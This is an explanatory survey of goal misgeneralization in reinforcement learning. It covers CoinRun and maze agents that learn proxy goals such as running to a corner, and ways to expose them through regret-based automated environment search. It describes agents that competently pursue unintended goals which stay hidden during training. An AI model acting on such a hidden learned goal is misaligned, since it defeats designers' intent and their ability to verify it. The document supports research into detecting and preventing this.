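# Automated environment search for exposing learned proxy goals

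## Learned proxy goals and why training does not reveal them

Reinforcement learning uses rewards to train a computer program, called an agent. The agent acts in an environment step by step, a reward function scores what happens, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to raise its score. Sometimes an agent that scores well has learned an objective its designer never intended, and nobody notices because the intended and learned objectives call for the same behaviour in every training situation. Automated environment search is a way to detect this. A program searches large numbers of possible environments for those where the two objectives call for different behaviour.

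In a simple example, the agent is a mouse in a maze with a piece of cheese. At each step the mouse moves up, down, left or right. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each move in each state of the maze. Reaching the cheese gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and nothing else gives a reward. The return is the total reward of an episode, with later rewards discounted. Reaching the cheese on the d-th move gives a return of γ^(d−1), where γ is slightly below 1, so shorter routes give higher returns. A level is one maze with fixed positions for the walls, the cheese and the mouse's start, and a level generator is a program that produces levels at random.

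Suppose the generator varies the walls and the mouse's starting position but always puts the cheese in the top-left corner. The intended goal is "go to the cheese", and "go to the top-left corner" is a proxy goal, meaning an unintended goal that leads to nearly the same behaviour in training but different behaviour in some other levels. A mouse that follows either goal takes the same routes on the training levels and earns the same return. Because the training algorithm works from returns, it does not push the agent from one goal towards the other. Testing on held-out levels from the same generator does not reveal the difference either. The difference shows only after a distribution shift, a change in the mix of levels the agent faces, such as a move to mazes with the cheese somewhere else.

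The same ambiguity arises outside mazes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes an agent trained to predict whether code is correct, using labels that are always right. The agent may learn to predict correctness, or to predict the label a human engineer would give. Both fit the training data perfectly, but their predictions differ on adversarial code.

### Wrong goal or lost skill

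An agent can do badly in a new level because it has lost its skills there, or because it keeps them but uses them to pursue a proxy goal, which is called goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that shows both failures under different conditions. Its task is to visit coloured spheres in an order that it does not know at the start, with a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, a partner that knows the order is often present, and following the partner works well. When the experimenters flipped the agent's visual input upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a loss of competence. When they swapped the partner for one that always takes a wrong order, the agent still steered around obstacles as well as before, but it followed the partner and kept collecting penalties. It scored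 far below a policy that moves at random, even though it could observe its past rewards.

The reward function in this example was correct throughout, so the problem differs from specification gaming, in which an agent scores highly on a badly written reward. An agent with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly on the designer's reward once the levels change.

The formal definitions differ a little. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, require that a policy earn low reward on the new levels and that its trajectories there be more probable for an agent that pursues some reward than for an unoptimised rule mapping observations to actions. They concede that this comparison quickly becomes intractable in large environments. Shah and colleagues add that the agent must still be capable of the intended task there, meaning that a little further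 tuning would get it to do the task well. Their definition describes behaviour, so a network can have a "goal" in this sense without representing one internally. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that Langosco, Koch and colleagues make goal-directedness precise but don't specify how low a "low" reward has to be.

### The demonstrations of 2022

Langosco and colleagues were the first to demonstrate learned proxy goals experimentally, using modified games from Procgen, a benchmark with procedurally generated levels. The agents were small even for the time. Each training run took about 30 hours on one graphics processor, usually with 100,000 levels and 200 million steps.

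CoinRun is the best-known example. The agent starts at the left of a two-dimensional platform level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for touching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. In the test levels, the experimenters placed the coin at random, and the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

This behaviour fits the proxy "run to the wall" as well as "run to the right". To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going. But the critic, a second network that estimates future return during training, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, so a single training run had given the critic a different proxy from the network that chooses the agent's actions.

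Success rates can make the *CoinRun* agent look better than it is, because coins often lie in its path. In a replication by the company Aligned AI, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found that the standard agent picked up the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, but a crude program that only ran and jumped to the right at random picked it up in 55.50%. Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible to test whether their agent was pursuing it, and the agent's reward barely changed.

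The two maze experiments use different cues. In one, Langosco and colleagues followed a suggestion by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger and kept the cheese in the upper right corner during training. When the cheese was then placed at random, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. In the other, the training target was a yellow diagonal line at a random place, so position was not a useful cue. The test mazes held a red line and a yellow gem, and the agent went for the gem 89% of the time (102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the way to the gem). This is a failure if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines but not if the designer wanted it to seek yellow things, and the training reward was consistent with both goals.

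In the keys-and-chests game, the agent collects keys, uses one key per chest, and earns reward only for opening chests. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. On the test levels, the agent went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless to it. Collecting keys was an imperfect proxy even in training, but it was a means to opening chests and happened more often than the reward, which may be why the agent learned it. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour proxies that are easier to detect than the intended goal or that occur more often.

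Shah and colleagues described a wider range of cases. In one of their grid games, an agent earns reward for apples, loses reward when a monster catches it, and can pick up shields that destroy monsters on contact. They trained it on 25-step episodes, during which monsters are almost always around, and tested it on 200-step episodes. Once the monsters were gone, the agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Its training rewards distinguished the two goals, since it had often been rewarded for apples and never for shields. But a policy that always prefers shields does well over 25 steps, and that was enough for training to produce one. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not have the problem. Outside reinforcement learning, the 280-billion-parameter language model Gopher was prompted with ten worked examples that each contained two unknown variables. When given a sum with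 no unknowns, it responded with "What's 6?"

### How much variation removes the effect

In CoinRun, a little variation in the coin's position during training was enough to make a large difference to the agent's behaviour. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent did much better on the test levels, and larger shares improved it further. Shah and colleagues varied the position in every level, but only within the rightmost 20% of the level, and the agent went on to collect coins anywhere.

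The proxy goal was harder to remove in the maze. Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the upper right corner and widened the region in stages. Performance improved as the region grew, but the agent kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large. This somewhat surprised the experimenters, because by then going to the corner was no longer a reliable way to get the cheese.

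A study of one such agent suggests that an agent can follow the intended goal in some mazes and the proxy in others, in a fairly regular way. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network trained with the cheese somewhere in the top right 5×5 squares. They tested it in about 5,000 mazes with a fork where one path led to the cheese and the other to the top right corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A simple statistical model predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy from three distances, all involving the cheese. The agent was more likely to reach cheese that was close in a straight line, even when the path to it was no shorter. A tester who tried only a handful of mazes with the cheese nearby could easily conclude that the agent had learned the intended goal.

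It is also hard to predict which cue an agent will learn to pursue. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents to reach objects of a given shape and colour, some on one target and some on two in succession. They then let each agent choose between pairs of objects in 276 new kinds of maze. A single score per object, fitted separately for each agent, predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the pairs left out of the fitting. But shape influenced these preferences more strongly than colour did, whereas the 2022 agent had preferred the yellow gem to the line. The two experiments differ in many details, and no one has shown which difference accounts for the reversal.

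All the remedies above require the designer to suspect the right proxy first. A designer would randomise the coin's position only if they suspected that position mattered, and the experimenters suspected it because they had built the levels around that proxy. Shah and colleagues name this as a core difficulty, because a designer would have to anticipate every relevant kind of diversity before deployment, and training always leaves many features of the world fixed.

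### Levels that tell two goals apart

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) recasts the problem as one of classifying levels. For a policy π in a level θ, V(π, θ) is the expected return under the intended goal and Ṽ(π, θ) is the expected return under the proxy goal. A policy is proxy-optimal in θ if no other policy has a higher Ṽ there.

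- A level θ is **non-distinguishing** if every proxy-optimal policy is also optimal for the intended goal: argmax Ṽ(·, θ) ⊆ argmax V(·, θ).
- A level θ is **C-distinguishing**, for a constant C ≥ 0, if some proxy-optimal policy falls short of the best intended return by more than C: V(π, θ) < max V(·, θ) − C for some π in argmax Ṽ(·, θ).

The two goals play different roles here, because the question is whether training in a level can ever penalise pursuing the proxy. In a non-distinguishing level it cannot, since every way of following the proxy perfectly also achieves the intended goal perfectly. The constant C sets how large a shortfall must be to count, a threshold that "low reward" left unspecified.

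Three nine-square mazes illustrate the definitions. M is the mouse, C the cheese and # a wall. The proxy gives a reward of 1 for the first visit to the top-left square, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and an episode ends when the mouse reaches the cheese.

```
 corner maze     open maze     walled maze

    C . .          . . C          . # C
    . . .          . . .          . . #
    . . M          . . M          . . M
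```

In the corner maze, the cheese is four moves away, so the best return is 0.9³ = 0.729. A proxy-optimal policy takes a shortest path to the corner, which is also a shortest path to the cheese, so it gets the same return and the level is non-distinguishing.

The cheese in the open maze is two moves away and the best return is 0.9. A proxy-optimal mouse must reach the corner in four moves without touching the cheese, because touching it would end the episode before the mouse got there. Its later moves don't affect the proxy return. It may stay in the corner permanently and earn nothing, a shortfall of 0.9, or walk on to the cheese, arrive on the sixth move and earn 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, a shortfall of about 0.31. Since the definition needs only *some* proxy-optimal policy to fall short, the open maze is C-distinguishing for every C below 0.9. This doesn't determine how much a particular proxy-following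 agent loses there, which is why Abdel Sadek and colleagues call such levels, in full, "possibly" distinguishing.

The walled maze is a non-distinguishing level, even though the cheese is far from the corner. No route leads to the cheese, so every policy earns zero under the intended goal and is therefore optimal, including those that head for the corner. Training on this level would teach the agent nothing about cheese. If the walls instead closed off the corner and left the cheese within reach, every policy would be equally good for the proxy, including one that never moves, and the level would count as distinguishing.

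Every level belongs to one of the two classes when C = 0, but some belong to neither when C is larger. For example, in a bigger maze with the cheese twenty moves away, the best return is 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.135, so no policy can fall short of the best return by more than 0.135. If C is 0.2, the level is not C-distinguishing even when an agent ignores the cheese.

A **proxy-distinguishing distribution shift** is a change in how common C-distinguishing levels are. In training, a share α of the levels is C-distinguishing and the rest are non-distinguishing. In deployment, a larger share β is C-distinguishing. The shift is worrying when α is near 0 and β is near 1. In the original CoinRun experiment α was 0, and in the version with a few moved coins it was about 0.02.

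If returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a policy that follows the proxy perfectly in every level loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each of the others, so its average return in training is within α of the best possible. Real training never reaches the exact optimum. If α is 0.001 and training stops within 0.01 of the best average return, a policy that pursues the wrong goal in every level can meet that standard. In deployment, the same policy can fall short by more than β × C on average. The argument shows that this outcome is possible, but not whether a given algorithm will produce it. Later maze experiments did find misgeneralization at small non-zero α.

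So the remedy is to find distinguishing levels and give them more weight. This is difficult because the definitions above depend on the proxy. Someone who knew Ṽ could check levels one at a time, as with the three mazes, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues do not assume that anyone knows it. They assume that the agent can train in a distinguishing level once the search finds it, and that the reward function is reliable there, though they admit it may not be in unusual corner cases. The search also cannot find a distinguishing level if none is available before deployment.

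A search program therefore starts with a space of levels, a reward function for the intended goal, and an agent whose behaviour it can observe. It has to find levels that distinguish the proxy goal from the intended one without a description of the proxy. It usually does this using regret, the gap between the best possible return in a level and the agent's return there, which it can estimate without specifying a proxy.

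## What the search is told to maximise

A search program ranks levels by a score, which determines which levels it keeps. Suppose a mouse has learned to run to the top-left corner in every maze, wherever the cheese is. A good score would be high in levels where this habit makes the mouse miss the cheese and low in all others. The four levels below show where the usual scores fail to do this. The discount factor is 0.9, so if the cheese is d steps away, the best possible return is 0.9^(d−1). The corner is always five steps from the start.

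- In the *corner level*, the cheese is in the corner. The mouse reaches it on the fifth step and earns 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656, which is the best possible return.
- In the *sealed level*, walls surround the cheese and no policy can reach it.
- In the *bypass level*, the cheese is three steps away. The mouse runs past it to the corner and earns nothing, although the best return is 0.9² = 0.81.
- In the *stuck level*, the cheese is also three steps away, but the mouse gets stuck at a wall on its way to the corner and earns nothing.

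Only the bypass level shows the mouse competently pursuing the wrong goal. The table gives the scores, where p is the share of episodes in which the mouse gets the cheese. The proxy return comes from a reward of 1 for the mouse's first visit to the corner.

| Level | Best return | Mouse's return | Low-return score | Regret | Learnability, p(1 − p) | Proxy return minus intended return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
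| Corner | 0.656 | 0.656 | −0.656 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sealed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.656 |
| Bypass | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.656 |
| Stuck | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |

### Low return

The simplest score is −V(π, θ), the agent's expected return with the sign reversed. The sealed level scores as high as the bypass and stuck levels, because the mouse earns nothing in any of them. Sealed levels are also easy to find, since a few walls around the cheese are enough to make one.

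This is a problem for training too. Training against such a search is meant to produce an agent with the highest possible worst-case return. If the level space contains even one sealed level, the worst-case return is zero for every policy, so the corner-running mouse meets the objective as well as any other policy. Banning sealed levels helps only partly. If the hardest remaining maze has the cheese twenty steps away, no policy can have a worst-case return above 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.135. A policy that earns 0.135 in every maze is then optimal, even though another policy could earn 0.81 in the bypass level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

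Abdel Sadek and colleagues also ran the experiment, using three algorithms that store high-scoring levels in a buffer and train the agent on them. They replaced the usual score, an estimate of regret, with the negative of the agent's latest average return. The resulting agents did badly both when the cheese was in the corner and when it had been moved. The buffers quickly filled with levels where the agent earned nothing. In the maze game, about 80% of the stored levels were unsolvable for most values of α, compared with about 18% of the levels that the generator produces with the cheese in the corner. The researchers suspect that training failed mainly because the agents never came across a reward to learn from.

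The unsolvable share was only around 50% at one end of the range of α. The paper's text gives this end as α = 0, where every training level has the cheese in the corner, but that is probably a misprint for α = 1. The same passage says the unsolvable share falls as α rises because walls block off a corner more easily than an interior square. Only about 7% of the levels with randomly placed cheese are unsolvable.

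A reliable check for solvability would remove much of the problem. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated robot to drive to a target, using levels with a high value of 1 − p. This score produced some of the most robust agents in their comparison when they restricted the search to solvable levels, but it did poorly without the restriction because it favoured unsolvable ones.

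### Regret

Regret builds the solvability check into the score, by comparing the agent's return with the best one possible in the same level:

G(π, θ) = max V(·, θ) − V(π, θ)

The sealed level now scores zero, since the best policy earns nothing there either. The bypass and stuck levels both score 0.81. Regret is calculated from returns alone, and the agent earns the same return in both levels, so a search that uses only regret cannot rank one above the other. High regret is evidence that the agent could have done better, but it does not show whether the cause is a proxy goal or a missing skill.

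A small inefficiency can also have higher regret than a complete failure. Suppose the cheese is one step away and the mouse takes four steps to reach it. Its regret is 1 − 0.729 = 0.271, about twice the 0.135 it loses by ignoring cheese twenty steps away. The effect is much weaker with the discount factor of 0.999 that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used, because cheese twenty steps away is still worth about 0.98.

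The main attraction of regret is a guarantee about training. In unsupervised environment design, an algorithm keeps choosing the agent's training levels, usually to maximise its regret. The part that proposes or selects the levels is the environment designer. The agent, in turn, trains to do well in those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show what would follow if both sides succeeded:

1. Suppose the agent can see the whole level. A single policy can then act optimally in every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero.
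2. Suppose training ends with a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum. Its regret is then at most ε in every level.
3. The average over any mix of levels is also at most ε, so the policy loses no more than ε in deployment, however common distinguishing levels are there.

This argument does not depend on the share α. A proxy-following policy can go undetected in ordinary training when α is small, but under the regret objective one distinguishing level with high regret is enough to disqualify it. The guarantee weakens gradually if the environment designer is imperfect. If the designer's levels come within δ of the highest possible regret, and the policy is within ε of the best response to them, the loss in deployment is at most ε + δ. Conversely, any policy that stays within ε of the best return under every possible mix of levels has a worst-case regret of at most ε.

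Regret suits this problem because the argument does not use a description of the proxy. But the argument assumes that the environment designer can measure regret and find the levels where it is highest. Measuring regret is hard because the formula contains the best possible return.

### Estimating the best return

In a small game, a program can compute the best return exactly. For the cheese maze, Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a standard algorithm to find the shortest-path length d, then calculated γ^(d−1), which is zero when there is no route. Their keys-and-chests game needed much more computation. With three keys and ten chests, or ten keys and three chests, there are 21,600 orders in which a mouse could collect three keys and open three chests. Their solver evaluates every order in each level and takes the highest return. They included it to simulate a better estimator than is available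 in practice.

Even with an exact solver, the regret estimate contains some noise, because the agent's average return comes from a limited number of episodes. A search that keeps the highest-scoring levels will tend to keep those where the agent was unlucky.

Where no solver exists, a common substitute for the best possible return is the highest return the agent has earned in that level. In a deterministic game, this substitute can be too low but never too high, and it is least accurate when the agent follows its proxy consistently. A mouse that has never touched the cheese in the bypass level has a highest return of zero, so its estimated regret is zero instead of 0.81. If it once wandered into the cheese on the sixth step, its estimated regret rises to 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. The estimator therefore depends on the agent doing the right thing by accident, which happened too rarely in keys and chests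 for the estimator to work. In a game with random events, the substitute can also be too high, because one lucky episode may earn more than the best expected return.

Another way to estimate the best return is to train a second agent and use its return, as the algorithm PAIRED does. FARR, published by Lanier and colleagues in 2022, trains a policy to solve each level that it scores. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this takes a lot of computation when tasks are slow to learn, so a designer with a fixed amount of computation has to choose between accurate estimates and a large number of levels. The paper's own method is for tasks where the agent must avoid unsafe states and some levels may have no safe solution. It trains a classifier to predict whether a level is feasible, and uses the prediction in place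 of the best return.

#### Estimates that rely on the critic

The two most widely used estimates need less computation because they reuse the critic's predictions of future return. V̂(oₜ) is the prediction at step t of an episode with T steps, and R_max is the highest return seen in the level.

- Maximum Monte Carlo, or MaxMC, is the average of R_max − V̂(oₜ) over the episode.
- Positive value loss, or PVL, works with the critic's surprise at each step, δₜ = rₜ + γV̂(oₜ₊₁) − V̂(oₜ), where rₜ is the reward. For every step it adds up the surprises from there to the end of the episode, with less weight on later ones. It sets negative sums to zero and averages the results.

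The two estimates can be far too low if the critic has also learned the proxy. Suppose the mouse's critic has seen only mazes with the cheese in the corner, and predicts 0.656 at the start of the bypass level, rising to 1 one step before the corner. Each prediction equals the discounted value of the next (0.9 × 0.729 = 0.656, and so on), so there is no surprise along the way. When the mouse reaches the corner and finds no cheese, the surprise is negative and PVL discards it, so PVL is zero in the level that the search should find. MaxMC does no better on the way to the corner. Even if the mouse has already found the shortest route, so that R_max is 0.81, the critic's five predictions average 0.82 and the difference is slightly below zero.

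Rutherford and colleagues found that the two estimates were also unreliable in ordinary use. They collected 2,500 levels of the robot task, spread evenly over success rates from 0 to 1, and compared the scores with the agent's success rate. MaxMC rose slightly with the success rate, although a measure of regret should fall. PVL was very noisy and gave high scores to many levels that the agent had already solved. On the levels in the buffers of the algorithms that used these scores, the agent's mean success rate ranged from 84% to 97%. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the cause is the critic, which cannot judge a position well because the robot sees only its immediate surroundings. The 1 − p score on solvable levels, which is close to true regret, did well in the same task, so the problem seems to be the estimates and not regret itself.

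Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, argue that PVL looks at the wrong surprises. In a challenging level the agent should do worse than the critic expects, but PVL counts only the cases where it does better. Their replacement, maximised negative advantage, takes the highest return that the critic predicted at any point over the next n steps, including rewards already collected, and subtracts what the agent went on to get:

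Ĝₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ = V̂ₙᵐᵃˣ(sₜ) − (rewards over the next n steps + γⁿV̂(sₜ₊ₙ))

The rewards and predictions are discounted back to step t. The final score averages this quantity over different values of n and over the episode. In a deterministic game with an accurate critic, the highest prediction is a return that some policy could achieve, so the difference is at most the regret.

The new score has an advantage in the bypass level. The critic expects cheese in the corner and predicts 1 just before the mouse gets there, but the mouse finds none, so the difference at that step can reach 1. The same gap between prediction and reward occurs in the sealed level, and Mead and colleagues recognise that an overoptimistic critic can give high scores to unsolvable levels. They therefore set the score to zero if the agent has never solved the level. This removes the sealed level, but it also removes the bypass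 level if the mouse has never touched the cheese there. Even a mouse that gets the cheese in 5% of its episodes has a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row.

Mead and colleagues tested their score in mazes where the agent sometimes has to fetch a key and unlock a door before it can reach its target. Very few randomly generated mazes require the key. With prioritized level replay, which stores high-scoring random levels and trains on them again, MaxMC and PVL produced agents that did extremely poorly on test mazes that required it, while the new score did much better. Like distinguishing levels, these mazes are rare and the agent's usual behaviour fails in them. However, an agent that has never learned to use a key lacks a skill and need not have a proxy goal, and the experiments did not include agents with known proxy goals.

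*TRACED* (2025) tries to repair PVL by adding a second term, which measures the mismatch between predicted and actual transitions from one state to the next. The paper proves that with the right weight on this term, the bound on the worst-case error in estimating regret is smaller than with PVL alone. That weight depends on constants a designer would have to know or tune, and no weight removes the error entirely. The extra term probably would not help much with proxy goals like the mouse's, because moving the cheese changes neither the walls nor the effect of a step.

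### Learnability

Some researchers have stopped estimating regret and instead score each level by how useful it is for training. This score, called learnability, is p(1 − p), where p is the share of episodes in the level in which the agent succeeds. It is highest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time, and zero when the agent always succeeds or always fails. Rutherford and colleagues take the formula from Tzannetos and colleagues. They justify it by treating p as the chance of a successful episode to learn from and 1 − p as the room for improvement. They also note that the formula gives the variance of the outcome.

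The algorithm tries the agent on thousands of random levels, keeps those with the highest learnability and mixes them with random levels in training. The agent solved the selected levels 59% of the time on average. Robustness was measured on the levels where each agent did worst, out of 10,000 sampled solvable levels. Agents trained with learnability outperformed those trained with MaxMC or PVL in two robot tasks and two grid games, though in one of the grid games the only comparison was with MaxMC. Of the other scores tried in the single-robot task, only the one based on true solvability produced agents that matched the learnability-trained agents on both the worst levels and a set of hand-designed ones.

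Learnability, though, can miss levels that would expose a proxy goal. A mouse that always runs past the cheese has p = 0 in the bypass level, so the level scores zero, the same as the sealed one. Learnability can pick out a distinguishing level only if the agent sometimes achieves the intended goal there, perhaps through random exploration. This suits a training curriculum, because an agent learns little from a level where it never earns a reward. But a tester who wants to expose a proxy goal needs levels where the agent consistently fails although it could succeed, and these have the highest regret and the lowest learnability. Abdel Sadek and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had studied learnability in connection with goal misgeneralization.

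There is some evidence that the score also misses rare kinds of level in ordinary training. It did poorly in the key-and-door mazes of Mead and colleagues, who suggest that an episode's final outcome may not contain enough information in such games.

Learnability has nevertheless become more widely used. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses it to choose levels, citing the poor record of MaxMC and PVL. The basic formula applies only when each outcome is a success or a failure. For other tasks, Rutherford and colleagues suggest using the variance of the agent's returns, and Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) show in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* that this variance equals learnability when the return is either 0 or 1. Like learnability, the variance gives a score of zero to a level where the agent ignores the cheese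 every time, because the agent's returns do not vary.

### Regret that no agent can remove

Monette and colleagues also object that an agent may have nothing to learn from a level with high regret. In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) call the resulting problem regret stagnation, which arises when the agent cannot see everything that matters.

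One example uses two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent. The target is on the left in the first maze and on the right in the second. Reaching it earns 1 and choosing the wrong side earns −1. An agent that always goes left has no regret in the first maze and a regret of 2 in the second. Choosing a side at random minimises its worst-case regret, giving an average return of 0 and a regret of 1 in both mazes. The level space also contains ordinary mazes, where reaching the target earns 0.9 and failing earns nothing, so regret there is never above 0.9. An environment designer that maximises regret will therefore keep choosing the T-mazes, although the agent has nothing more to learn from them, and will never select an ordinary maze, even if the agent does very badly in them.

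For the same reason, the guarantee above needs a correction when the agent sees only part of the level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues add a term to the possible loss in deployment: the lowest achievable worst-case regret over all levels, minus the lowest achievable average regret on the deployment levels. In this example the worst-case regret is 1, because of the T-mazes, and the average regret is 0 if deployment consists of ordinary mazes that one policy can solve. The guarantee therefore allows a loss of 1 in mazes where no return exceeds 0.9, so an agent with a proxy goal could ignore the target every time and still satisfy the guarantee.

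Beukman and colleagues propose solving the problem in rounds. The first round is the usual regret game. When it settles, the designer sets aside the levels it has been choosing, and the agent's behaviour is fixed in every situation that can occur in them. The second round repeats the game on the remaining levels, and the agent may change its behaviour only in situations that the fixed part does not cover. Further rounds follow until no levels remain. They prove that no round makes the agent worse in the levels already set aside, and that the worst-case regret over the remaining levels never rises.

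ReMiDi, a simplified version of the method, was tested in a game with 64 levers, one of which is correct. In some levels the agent can see which lever is correct, and pulling it earns 1 while any other lever earns −1. In the others the answer is hidden and all rewards are ten times as large. Random guessing in these levels earns about −9.7 on average, so the regret is about 19.7 and cannot be reduced. When the answer is visible, regret is at most 2. Prioritized level replay trained almost entirely on the hidden-answer levels, and its agent failed even when it could see the answer. The ReMiDi agent guessed equally badly when the answer was hidden but always pulled the right lever when it was visible. In a set of walking tasks, ReMiDi also beat a regret-maximising designer and a return-minimising one, both of which had trained the agent mostly on levels where it had to guess an unknown action.

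ReMiDi has to determine whether a given sequence of observations and actions could have occurred in an earlier group of levels. Beukman and colleagues could compute this exactly in their small environments, but it may be impossible in practice. The theory also requires each round to reach an equilibrium, which training doesn't guarantee. Beukman and colleagues designed their environments to expose the problem, and they concede that it had not been serious in many earlier benchmarks, partly because imperfect estimates of regret hide it. They so expect it to matter more as estimates improve and environments become more complex.

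### Scores that use a guess at the proxy

None of the scores so far separates the bypass level from the stuck level. A designer who suspects a particular proxy can separate them by writing a reward function for it and calculating the proxy return Ṽ(π, θ). The obvious score is Ṽ(π, θ) − V(π, θ), which is high when the agent does well by the proxy and badly by the intended goal. This score is 0.656 in the bypass level and 0 in the stuck level, but it is also 0.656 in the sealed level, where the mouse loses no reward by going to the corner. Multiplying the proxy return by regret instead gives 0.656 × 0.81 ≈ 0.53 in the bypass level and zero in the other three.

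A search that scores levels by the designer's suspected proxy goal can find only what the designer has already thought of. If the designer suspects that the mouse prefers the bottom-right corner, the bypass level scores zero. A partly wrong guess may be harder to notice. In CoinRun, a search based on "run to the wall" would produce plenty of high scores, even though the agent ran through any end wall that let it pass.

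Some proxies are also hard to write down. Abdel Sadek and colleagues never trained on a proxy reward, but they measured proxy returns afterwards to check that their failing agents could still pursue something. In the two maze games, they counted visits to the corner or to a dish. For keys and chests, they could not settle on one formula. A reward of 1 − η for each key and η for each chest would express that the agent overvalues keys, but η could be any number between 0 and 1, and each value calls for a somewhat different route through the maze. Instead, they reported the average number of keys the mouse was carrying.

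## How candidate environments are produced

A search program needs a way to produce levels before it can score them. The simplest way is to draw them at random. PAIRED trains a network to build levels, robust prioritized level replay stores the highest-scoring random draws, and ACCEL makes small changes to the levels it has stored. These methods can vary only the features that someone has made variable.

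### The parameter space

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, start from a game with some features left open, which they call free parameters. The parameter space Θ is the set of all levels that the values of these parameters can produce. In one of their examples, the developer of a robot that picks objects out of a warehouse bin may not know how the objects will be piled up, but can make their positions free parameters. A parameter, such as an extra force on a robot's joints, can also change during an episode.

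In the cheese maze of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the parameters are the wall layout on a 13×13 grid, the cheese's position and the mouse's starting position, which give 169 × 168 × 2¹⁶⁷ levels, or about 5 × 10⁵⁴. The cheese is in the top-left corner in 1 of every 169 levels. Distinguishing levels are therefore very common in the parameter space, and they are rare in training only because the level generator nearly always puts the cheese in the corner. A search that doesn't rely on this generator could reach them even if the generator never produces one.

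No search can reach a level outside the parameter space. Suppose the cheese is always yellow and nothing else in the maze is. "Go to the cheese" and "go to yellow things" then lead to the same behaviour in every level. An agent that pursues yellow things perfectly has zero regret everywhere, and more computation will not change that. To expose this proxy, the designer would have to make the colour of the cheese a parameter, or add a second yellow object that can appear anywhere. This takes some foresight, but less than guessing the proxy, because the designer only has to let colour vary and the search can test whether it matters.

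The original experiments had several such limits. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) trained a simulated racing car on closed tracks, each defined by up to 12 control points, and tested it on copies of 20 Formula One circuits, which 12 points cannot describe. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) trained a two-legged walker in a space with five parameters, which covered stumps, pits and rough ground but not stairs. Its best agents crossed 44% to 73% of the test levels with a single obstacle type from the training space, and 12% of those with stairs. The failures on stairs probably reflect a missing skill rather than a proxy goal, but the search would also miss a proxy that depends on a feature it cannot generate.

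Jiang and colleagues say that their methods cannot be expected to prepare an agent for deployment if the parameter space does not match deployment conditions well enough, and they call the choice of parameters an important problem for future research. Making everything variable does not easily solve this problem. ALP-GMM, an earlier method for choosing training levels, had been tested on the walker with two parameters, and it did poorly when Parker-Holder and colleagues tested it with eight.

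### Random generation

Domain randomization trains an agent on a level generator's output without any selection. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use two generators for the cheese maze. One puts the cheese in the top-left corner, makes each remaining square a wall with 25% probability, and puts the mouse on a free square. The other places the walls first and then puts the cheese and the mouse on random free squares. Each training level comes from the random-cheese generator with probability α and from the corner generator otherwise.

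The same procedure works as a search if the program scores the agent on each level it draws. The chance of drawing at least one distinguishing level in n independent draws is

1 − (1 − α)ⁿ

If one level in 10,000 is distinguishing, finding the first takes 10,000 draws on average. The chance of finding one within that many draws is about 63%, and a 95% chance takes 29,956 draws. In general, a 95% chance takes about 3/α draws, where α is the fraction of levels that are distinguishing, so if these levels were ten times rarer, it would take about 300,000. The cheese maze takes slightly more draws because the random-cheese generator sometimes produces an unsolvable maze or puts the cheese in the corner. Together these cases raise the average from 10,000 draws to about 10,800.

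How much time and compute this takes depends on the simulator. An episode in the cheese maze lasts at most 128 steps, so 30,000 levels take at most about 3.8 million steps, or 2% of the 200 million that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used to train an agent. If an episode took a minute, the same search would take 500 hours. If each level needs several episodes to score, these totals grow in proportion.

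Domain randomization produces distinguishing levels in this example but has no way to single them out. The training runs used 256 parallel copies of the maze and ran each copy for 128 steps before every update. If each copy gets a new level after every update, 200 million steps cover about 1.56 million levels. With α at 0.0001, around 156 of these would come from the random-cheese generator. The agent would see each of them once, among about 10,000 ordinary levels, and the training algorithm would give it no extra weight.

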